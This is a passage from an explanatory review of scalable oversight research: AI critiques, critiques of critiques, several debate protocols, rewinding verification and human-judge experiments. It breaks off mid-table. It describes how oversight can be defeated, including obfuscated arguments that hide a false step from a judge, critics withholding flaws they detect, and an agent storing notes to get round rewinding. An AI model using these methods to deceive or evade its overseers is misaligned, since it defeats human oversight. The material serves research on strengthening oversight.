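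The agent can plan and draft the novel in any way, and people judge only the finished text. Only this evaluation is split up, so the helper's tasks are all evaluation subtasks. As with WebGPT's queries, nobody would have to judge the search terms behind the report on blood thinners, but in recursive reward modelling a helper could look for important trials missing from the report.

In the simplest case, one agent proposes a plan and a second names the plan's largest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how much it matters, then accepts or rejects the plan. Suppose the first agent proposes that a hospital switch 1,000 patients to drug A on 1 March, and the second objects that the pharmacy has enough for only 400. A pharmacist can confirm the shortage from the stock list, and it is serious. An objection that 1 March is a Sunday might be true but would hardly matter.

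Let φ(*x*, *y*) mean that plan *x* holds up against objection *y*. The first agent looks for a plan that shows ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*) is true, meaning that some plan holds up against every objection. The person checks only one objection and relies on the second agent to have found the strongest. Leike and colleagues compare this to complexity theory, where adding more alternations between ∃ and ∀ allows a formula to express harder problems. The comparison is loose, because the theory assumes the strongest possible objection and a trained agent offers only the strongest it can find. The second agent also wins when the plan fails, so training will reward exaggerated objections if the person cannot recognise them.

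The person also has to cover every aspect of the result, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. In the novel example, none of the four helper tasks would reveal a plot copied from an obscure book. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation and another name any aspects the first has left out. They leave open whether a helper's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the agents trained with its help.

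### Confirming a flaw and confirming that there are none

A helper's output is easier to check than the answer it concerns if it shows the person where to look. If a helper reports a spelling mistake on page 212 of a novel, the person only has to turn to that page, whereas confirming that the novel has no spelling mistakes requires reading all of it. Similarly, one earlier paper with the same result is enough to prove that a research paper is not new, but no single document can prove that it is new. A plot summary doesn't show the person where to look, and its omissions are as hard to catch as those in the book summaries.

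Leike and colleagues recognise a related exception to the principle that evaluation is easier than doing the task, which is that judging a bare "yes" or "no" may be as hard as working out the answer. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again when the agent has to explain its answer. That works well for the verdict "this report is flawed", where the explanation can be one wrong number, but explaining why the report has no flaws would mean going through all of it.

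Suppose 20 of 100 reports contain a serious flaw, and a critic finds and demonstrates the flaw in 12 of those 20. The doctor can confirm those 12. The critic finds nothing wrong with the other 88 reports, but eight of them are flawed, so finding nothing lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 20% to about 9%. If two more critics with the same success rate also found nothing, the chance would fall below 2%, provided that the three miss flaws independently. If all three miss the same flaws, it stays at about 9%.

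How the critic looked for flaws also matters. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 111 published physics papers. They raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers, but reading alone prompted such concerns for at most two. The agents had no instructions to criticise the papers, and with such instructions they might have found more by reading. Even so, if a helper has only read a paper and found no flaws, that is weak evidence that the paper's calculations are right.

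### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested critiques as a form of help, using OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The models summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and wrote critiques of summaries. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

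Such a critique lets the reader check an omission, because they know to look for the video game in the passage. Most of the models' critiques were about missing content of this kind.

In the main experiment, labellers listed faults in summaries, either alone or with the help of eight critiques written by a model. Other labellers had written some of the summaries to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the faults listed without help to be valid, and 71% of those listed with help. Labellers with critiques therefore found more real faults without becoming noticeably more gullible, but they still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

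The same experiment shows that a reader's failure to find a fault can be weak evidence that there is none. Labellers working alone found faults in 54% of the model's own summaries, and those with help found faults in 78%. Many of the extra faults were minor, and some may not have been real.

Saunders and colleagues also asked people to compare how helpful critiques were. People agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. It may be easy to confirm one fault and still hard to say which of two critiques is better.

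### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. One program was supposed to open only files in the folder `/safedir`, and it checked whether a file's path started with `/safedir`. The critic wrote that someone could bypass this check by giving another folder a similar name. A reader can confirm the flaw with one example, since `/safedir-private/salaries.txt` would pass the check. The critic also wrote that opening the file in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which was one of several comments that overstated a problem.

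To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and described them, then ranked critiques of the altered code. They agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. This is evidence that a specific flaw is easier to judge than the absence of further flaws. But the contractors had a description of the bug, which a judge of new code would not have.

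The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also invented more bugs. Critiques that made more claims generally caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. When contractors started from the critic's comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. These critiques were about as comprehensive as the critic's and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than contractors produced alone.

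McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critic had selected the answers in the first group, so the difference reflects that selection as well as how much the critiques helped people review them. The other 76% of the critic's reports took up reviewers' time without leading to such a change.

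The critiques did not significantly help contractors with difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. The researchers had generated many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart. They suspect that the critic failed because it had much less computation to find the bugs than they had used to generate the programs. Help for the judge may therefore have to improve as the work being judged does.

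### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

A model can also rate an answer as flawed without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The model's estimates led to better choices than its critiques did, and larger models did not close the gap.

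This may mean that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into words. The researchers also suggest a less worrying explanation, in which a model detects no particular flaw but recognises the style of a labeller who often writes poor summaries. The gap also depended on the task, and in arithmetic and reading comprehension, critiques led to better choices than the model's estimates did.

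In the work on code, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to estimate whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So the critics could describe some flaws that this model did not detect.

An estimate alone gives the judge no specific flaw to confirm. If a model estimates a 90% chance that the report on blood thinners has a serious flaw but cannot identify one, the doctor might sensibly read the report more closely. But if the doctor then finds nothing, they won't know whether the estimate was wrong or the flaw was too subtle to find.

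### Critiques of critiques

If a person cannot judge a critique, another agent could criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a critique of a critique is easier to produce than the critique itself, and that a critique of that is easier still.

The researchers first tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese examinations. Some participants answered a question alone. Others saw two of these answers with the reasoning behind them, compared them, and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also saw two of the resulting critiques, and in two tasks the researchers added a third level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average time in minutes in brackets.

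| Task | Answer alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 (18.4) | 58.1 (17.0) | 60.9 (15.8) | 67.2 (14.2) |
| Mathematics | 66.3 (14.6) | 82.5 (14.6) | 90.6 (15.5) | 93.8 (14.1) |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 (17.8) | 78.7 (13.9) | 84.4 (10.3) | – |
| Visual patterns | 65.0 (16.7) | 75.0 (16.0) | 79.7 (15.0) | – |
| Civil service test | 69.7 (16.3) | 84.4 (15.5) | 85.9 (12.6) | – |

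Accuracy rose with each level, and people usually took less time. But participants answered the original question at every level. The results show that they answered it better when they could see more of other people's work, but don't show that they could judge a critique more accurately than an answer.

Collecting more opinions could also have produced much of the second level's benefit. For the same total effort, a majority vote among first-level critiques came within four percentage points of a critique of critiques in mathematics, came within three in three other tasks, and matched it in Chinese reading. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so most of these differences amount to one or two questions.

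The times in the table don't include the work at lower levels. In English reading, two answers, two critiques and one critique of those critiques took about 87 minutes. This time matters less if AI systems produce everything except the final judgement.

The researchers tried this arrangement with two AI models on harder mathematics and English questions. On the mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time and the larger model 63.3%. People who saw two of that model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also saw its critiques reached 70.3%. With another level of critiques, accuracy fell to 65.6%. It also fell in two of the other three combinations of model and subject, and rose in the remaining one. In 10 of 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI outputs they had just read.

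However, Wen, Lou and colleagues left out the most worrying cases by removing every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. If a model always makes the same mistake, its answers agree and the person gets no warning. On the remaining questions the model's answers varied, so two of them would often disagree and alert the person to a problem.

When AI models also made the final judgement, the extra levels helped little. Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer about 1% of the time when both answers it saw were wrong, and it did no better when it saw two wrong critiques. With one right and one wrong input, it was right between 52% and 56% of the time at every level. These are small models from before 2026, and current ones may be much better at finding the error. The results still show that a chain of critiques can pass on a shared mistake instead of correcting it.

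### Help that influences the verdict

No one appears to have directly replicated these experiments, but two small studies from October 2026 looked at people using AI critiques in research. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people judged an AI-written critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper. All four found this easier than writing a full review. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, we can't tell whether the critique gave them a better common basis for judgement or drew them all to the same points and away from others.

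In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), 11 participants received AI critiques of their own study designs. One critique pointed out that a survey asked people who had said they owned no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher could confirm the mistake from the two questions. In another case, the AI criticized how a study screened its participants, and the researcher answered with a fact about recruitment. Nine participants found the system at least moderately useful, but only four thought it saved them time, and five spent longer than they would have on their own review.

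### Where the chain ends

Recursive reward modelling depends on eventually reaching a task that a person can judge. The experiments on critiques of critiques do not test this, because the final judge always had the original question and could try to answer it. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they do not know when a second step would be appropriate.

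Some chains end quickly. Suppose a critic says the report on blood thinners gives the wrong bleeding rate for one trial because it leaves out patients who stopped taking the drug. A second critic replies that the trial counted those patients, and cites a table. The doctor can settle the matter by checking the table, without evaluating the rest of the report.

Other chains lead back to the original difficulty. If the first critic objects that two trials are not comparable because their patients had different kidney function, the second may reply that the difference is too small to matter, and a third may dispute the method behind that reply. Each question is narrower than the last, but answering it may take more knowledge of statistics than the doctor has. Saunders and colleagues give an example in which the questions do not get narrower. Judging a plan to solve climate change may require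 answers to complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

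## Debate: checking one branch of an argument

In debate, as in recursive reward modelling, a person ends up judging something small, but two AI systems determine what that is by competing. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a model by having two copies of it argue in front of a human judge. Each copy answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, people can use the model's answer without running a debate.

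### From a large claim to a single leaf

In recursive debate, one debater (Alice) splits a claim into sub-claims and the other (Bob) picks one to attack. Alice then splits that sub-claim, and they continue until they reach a sub-claim that the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She has to split her total, so she says that 15 are in the lower half of the range and 11 in the upper half. The upper half contains only 10, so Bob attacks that count. Alice must then place the extra prime either between 51 and 75 or between 76 and 100, and Bob again attacks whichever count is wrong. After at most seven splits, Alice is claiming that one number is prime, perhaps 99, and the judge can see that it equals 9 × 11. Apart from that, the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up. For primes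 up to a billion, 30 splits would be enough, and the judge would still test only one number.

If Alice had told the truth, every range Bob could attack would lead to a number she was right about. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is generally harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win. They also prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question that a computer with limited memory could answer, even one that would take the computer an astronomically long time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

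The smaller counts are reasons for Alice's answer rather than parts of it, since someone who wants to know how many primes there are up to 100 doesn't need to know how many are between 76 and 88. Choosing which count to attack is an evaluation subtask, and the judge doesn't check whether Bob chose well. If he had attacked the lower half by mistake, the debate would have ended at a true leaf and Alice would have won with a wrong answer. The method therefore needs leaves that the judge can check and an opponent who can find a false one.

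Debates outside mathematics can also end in a leaf that a human can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value, and the programmer defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes a step that uses a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the organization running the program has a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

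A debate about the report on blood thinners could end just as neatly at a number in a table. But it could also end at how many extra bleeds are acceptable to prevent one stroke, and splitting that question further won't give it a clear-cut answer.

The sub-claims may also all be true without supporting the answer. Bob then has nothing false to attack, although Alice is misleading the judge. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported this problem from debates between people, along with a fix. Each round also includes the question of which answer the other sub-claims support, and the debaters can argue about that instead. This makes relevance a separate sub-claim, though the judge still has to be able to settle it.

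Irving and colleagues tested the idea only on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, and two search programs argued for different digits. The programs took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with the debaters' pixels. When the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance, accuracy with the debaters' pixels fell to 74.4%, because that debater could switch digits during the debate. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, so the evidence at the leaves was always genuine.

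### A false step that nobody can find

In the example about primes, Bob knows which count is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often make an argument whose flaw their opponents could not locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows the claim is false because he worked out the right answer another way, but neither he nor Alice knows which step is false. If Bob picks one step at random for the judge to check, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

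Now suppose that Alice is honest and all 100 steps are true, but Bob insists that one of them must be false and that he can't tell which. The judge sees almost the same debate as before, because Bob again objects to a long argument without naming an error, and the step that the judge checks is again almost certainly correct. Any rule for deciding such debates would either reject sound arguments by favouring Bob or accept unsound ones by favouring Alice.

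Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument. They start with a false claim F and a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. Alice argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so exactly one of her two steps is false. If A is true, the false step is the second; otherwise it is the first. Someone who knows nothing about A can only guess which. Alice can split both steps in the same way, using a new uncertain statement for each. After seven rounds, she has 128 steps, and still only one is false.

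A judge would soon grow suspicious if the uncertain statements had nothing to do with the question. Barnes and Christiano therefore advise a dishonest debater to choose statements that an honest one could plausibly use. They found such statements for all the physics problems they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

The honest arguments for these problems were not much easier to judge. Two of them had around 30 steps each before half of the argument was laid out. At the leaves, the largest disagreement was between a debater who was nearly certain of a statement and one who gave it a 96% chance. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

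Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. They doubt that this trick would work in a debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard and why a failure to find the error means little.

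One reader of their post suggested a similar defence for other subjects: the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this deceptive kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may have no argument for it that a layman could follow. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each can search the other's for unsupported statements. This works only for arguments short enough to write out.

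Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. If a person splits a question into sub-questions the model cannot answer, someone may have to examine the whole tree to tell whether the result is right.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if its conclusion were wrong. A random search would do so for an argument with few steps, and for one whose conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong.

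### Assigning probabilities to the steps

One response is to make the honest debater's work manageable by having the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind, in which the honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. For the large change to a program, though, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

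The same three researchers first published prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, still splits a claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, now assigns them probabilities instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in the next round.

In each round, Alice's reward is

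reward = *w* × *a* × (*v* − *p*)

*p* is the probability that Bob gave to the current claim in the previous round. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities settles the sub-claims, and *v* is 1 if they make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. In the last round, the human judge supplies *v* instead. Alice sets *a* to 1 if she thinks *p* is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she has no objection. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the weight *w* grows from round to round.

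Suppose a claim is true but Bob gives it a 20% chance, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the sub-claims then imply a 90% chance, he has contradicted himself and Alice gains 0.7 × *w* on average. He can avoid this by giving false probabilities to the sub-claims too, but Alice will then pursue the worst of those, and he eventually faces the judge's verdict, when the weight is greatest.

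This also deals with the false 100-step argument. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be false. He then gives the whole claim a probability of 0% and each step 99%, which is consistent. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, so her average gain is zero. Bob wins even though neither debater finds the error.

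But Bob could say the same about a true argument of 100 steps. Alice would then gain 0.01 whichever step she picked, which may be less than she loses because Bob assigned her true claim a probability of zero at the start. The two situations look the same under the protocol, so Bob wins in both.

To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. If each sub-claim's answer has at most a chance ε of changing, the answer to the whole claim must have at most a chance ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed limit. The 100-step argument needs a ρ of 100, because making one randomly chosen step false gives each step only a 1% chance of changing but always changes the conclusion.

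If Alice can find a stable way to split the problem and can answer every sub-question correctly, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/256. If Alice answers only 80% of the original questions correctly, a suitable strategy for Bob limits her to at most about 80% of that amount. Training that rewards Alice for winning should therefore push her towards correct answers. The method loses some true conclusions because it requires stability, but this doesn't let in false ones, since a false argument gains no advantage from being unstable.

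The guarantee has several limits:

- It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater on a particular one.
- Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists, and that he needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but their method for constructing him uses the correct answers. In practice, training would have to find him without those.
- Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy, so they suggest updating him several times for each update to her.
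- Their estimate of his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that prover-estimator debate might suit conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence, while a proof checker such as Lean could handle mathematical claims. A long proof is very unstable, since one false lemma can invalidate it, but Lean can check every step. To argue that a program works, Alice could supply many overlapping tests. Bob might doubt each test but still think the program probably works, given all of them together.

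### How much depends on a single error

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either wins by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on single errors or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. He doesn't have to estimate whether any sub-claim is true.

Everyone agrees in advance on how the sub-claims determine the answer. Suppose they agree to accept a claim if a majority of 99 relevant papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 1 in 4) of catching her. Eleven such picks would catch her about 96% of the time.

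Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single miscounted paper would now overturn the majority, so if Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. He would have to check all 50 to be sure.

Li and colleagues measure this difference with fractional block sensitivity. In these examples, it is the number of papers Alice says support the claim, divided by the smallest number of those papers that must be wrong if the claim is false. The other rows of the table use the same calculation.

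| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest that must be wrong if it is false | Chance that one random pick finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

When two-thirds of a very large number of papers support a claim, the sensitivity is exactly 4. The debaters set a limit on sensitivity in advance, and Alice loses if her argument exceeds it. With a limit of 4, she would lose with 50 papers out of 99, even if all 50 supported the claim, unless she found another way to argue for it.

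For other ways of combining sub-claims, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the sensitivity. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

If Alice chooses the papers herself, she could leave out 40 that contradict the claim, and everything she said about the other 99 might still be true. The judge could require a further sub-claim, that the list is complete. This sub-claim gets a weight of 1 because the conclusion fails without it, while each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17. The total weight rises from 3.9 to 4.9, so Bob picks the completeness sub-claim about 20% of the time.

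Adding this requirement is easy for Bob, but checking it brings back the difficulty with search terms. He can refute the sub-claim by naming a missing paper, if he knows of one. If he doesn't, the debaters have to split the sub-claim further, most obviously into claims that each of many possible searches finds nothing new. All of those claims must be true, so this part of the argument would be highly sensitive.

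The same is true of other claims that something is absent. "This report contains no serious error" is false if any of the report's statements contains one, so if the report makes 100 statements, the sensitivity is 100. By contrast, "most trials favour drug A" can still be true despite a few errors. Li and colleagues consider it natural to distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. That is reasonable, but people who oversee AI systems often want to establish such conclusions.

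### Three levels of 99 papers

Debate spares the judge even more checking when it has several levels. Suppose each of the 99 sub-claims rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the sensitivity is 4 at every level, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time, and the judge would check one leaf in each.

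With bare majorities at every level, the chance falls to 1 in 50³, or 1 in 125,000. If every claim requires all 99 of its sub-claims to be true, the chance can be as low as 1 in 99³, or 1 in 970,299. Picking sub-claims at random is then no better than searching the whole tree.

These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question separately, and each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. Alice still has to know the right answers to her sub-claims.

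Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of *d* levels, any method with at most an ε chance of error needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d* judgements. With three levels and a 5% chance of error, this is at least 58 judgements if ρ is 4 and more than 870,000 if ρ is 99. The total includes the judgements that Bob consults as well as the judge's own. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and both he and the judge can see the whole tree.

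The proof treats human judgement as a black box that anyone can query without seeing how it works. It also assumes that every leaf is a different question, because a single answer would settle them all if they were the same. In the model, one answer never helps to predict another. In practice it often would, since a judge who finds that one paper used invented data would distrust the same authors' other papers. Such connections can also make evidence look stronger than it is, which matters for safety assessments. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could analyse human judgement as completely as a computer program.

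### When the judge makes mistakes

In these protocols, the judge's verdict on a leaf is correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point this out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and model a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The person questions a single AI system, accepts a claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. As in Ought's experiments with film reviews, requiring more checks lets through fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones.

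The size of this tradeoff depends on the sensitivity. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, independently each time, and Alice loses if the judge rejects any. With a single level and a sensitivity of 4, an honest Alice would have about a 90% chance of winning over the 11 checks described above. With three levels and 190 runs, her chance would be only about 15%.

The judge could allow for mistakes by looking at how often Alice loses. An honest Alice would lose 1% of the runs, and if the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false leaves, a dishonest Alice would lose at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart takes many more runs, and more levels or greater sensitivity make it even harder.

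A judge may make fewer errors when checking smaller pieces. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule, where comparing two entries is easy but a tired organiser may not be able to read a long schedule reliably. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of revealing a problem. They prove that several small checks can meet a standard that a single large check cannot, but only if each small check is enough easier than the large one to make up for the greater number of checks. Their proof takes the person's error rates as given, and their simulations used AI models in place of people.

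The experiments with human judges, which the next section describes, are therefore a test of the leaves as well as of the debaters.

### Questioning a model that cannot remember

Debate also assumes that at least one debater argues for the truth. If both copies of a model share a false belief, or both would hide something, neither will attack the bad sub-claim. Li and colleagues' protocol relies less on Bob, because he only has to measure sensitivity and pick at random. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could do both.

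*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the second debater. Its method relies on people being able to save an AI model's state and restore it later. They can ask the model a question, restore the saved state, and ask another, and the model will have no record of the first. Barnes and Christiano had proposed something similar to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant. A judge would save a copy of a debater when it made the statement, and the opponent could question the copy later. The copy would have no information about which way the debate had gone.

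Guan and colleagues use rewinding to check a long computation that includes many questions for a human judge. The model first works out its answer, a claimed reply to each question, and a record of how the replies lead to the answer. The verifier, which can be a simple program, requests one small piece of this record at a time and rewinds the model before each request, so the model cannot adjust one piece to fit another it has already given. The verifier checks that the record is consistent, then compares a few of the claimed replies with the judge's real ones.

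This works only if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the replies would not change the answer. In a consistent record that leads to a wrong answer, more than that fraction of the replies must then be false, so a sample of roughly 1/ε replies has a good chance of including a false one. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, a wrong answer requires at least 17 false replies, so a randomly chosen reply has at least a 17% chance of being false. With 50 supporting papers, that chance can be as low as 1%. Robustness therefore excludes the same delicate arguments that sensitivity does.

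Guan and colleagues tested the method with an image classifier as the judge, like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. They ran it on computations of up to 67 million questions and set the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a trillion. The verifier typically asked the judge about 76 questions. For computations of more than about seven million questions, checking was also faster than running the computation directly, not counting the time the verifier needs to read through each new computation once beforehand.

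Someone has to write down the whole computation beforehand, including every question for the judge and the rule that combines the replies. A hospital might do this for a fixed list of papers, but it would have to choose the list first, and rewinding the model would not show whether a paper was missing from the list.

The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. For example, an AI agent that can save notes to a file could record each question and read the notes before answering the next one.

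## Human judges in debate experiments

Debate's guarantees assume that the judge can settle the leaf where the debate ends. Experiments with human judges could test this assumption, but none of the main ones used recursive debate. In each, the judge read the whole exchange, usually a few short speeches from each side, and chose an answer.

That differs from checking a leaf because the judge has to work out which claims matter, decide whom to believe about each, and weigh them together. In recursive debate, the debaters would narrow the dispute first. Ought's experiment with film reviews came closer to testing leaves, because its judges saw one step of an argument at a time, but its results were inconclusive.

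### Stories the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate hard questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one of two possible answers to a judge who had not read it. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

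In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single adviser, who had twice as much space per turn and had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Judges also stated how confident they were, and received a score for it:

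score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who answers 50% at the start and stops scores −1. One who gives the right answer only 5% after one extra round scores about −4.4, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, which have a single adviser. In consultancies, they would have scored better on average by answering 50% every time without hearing the adviser.

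The judge had to check only whether a quotation supported the answer and whether something else in the story changed its meaning, not whether the quotation was real. An opponent who knows the story can answer the second question by quoting the passage that was left out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

An opponent helps only if it finds the evidence and the judge notices it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater did not use important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. These percentages come from only about two dozen debates.

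The experiment had 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on a university debating team and six were members of the research team. The researchers added consultancy partway through, so debate and consultancy had different mixes of people. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and was poor at arguing for wrong answers, but this is probably weak evidence about current models.

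In 2024, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues each extended this work. Zhang and colleagues note that in all three studies, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But the size of the benefit depended on the task. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate worked well when the judge could not see the text, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and its advantage shrank when the judge could. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. Kenton and colleagues, who used AI models as judges, found that debate had a smaller advantage over the single adviser in mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem.

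### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues also investigated why debate sometimes fails on such tasks. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. The proposer always defended its own answer, which avoids the artificial handicap of having to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

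In this non-recursive debate, the judge read everything and then ruled on the complete answer. The table shows how many percentage points the critic added to the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had itself worked through the problem when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
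|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
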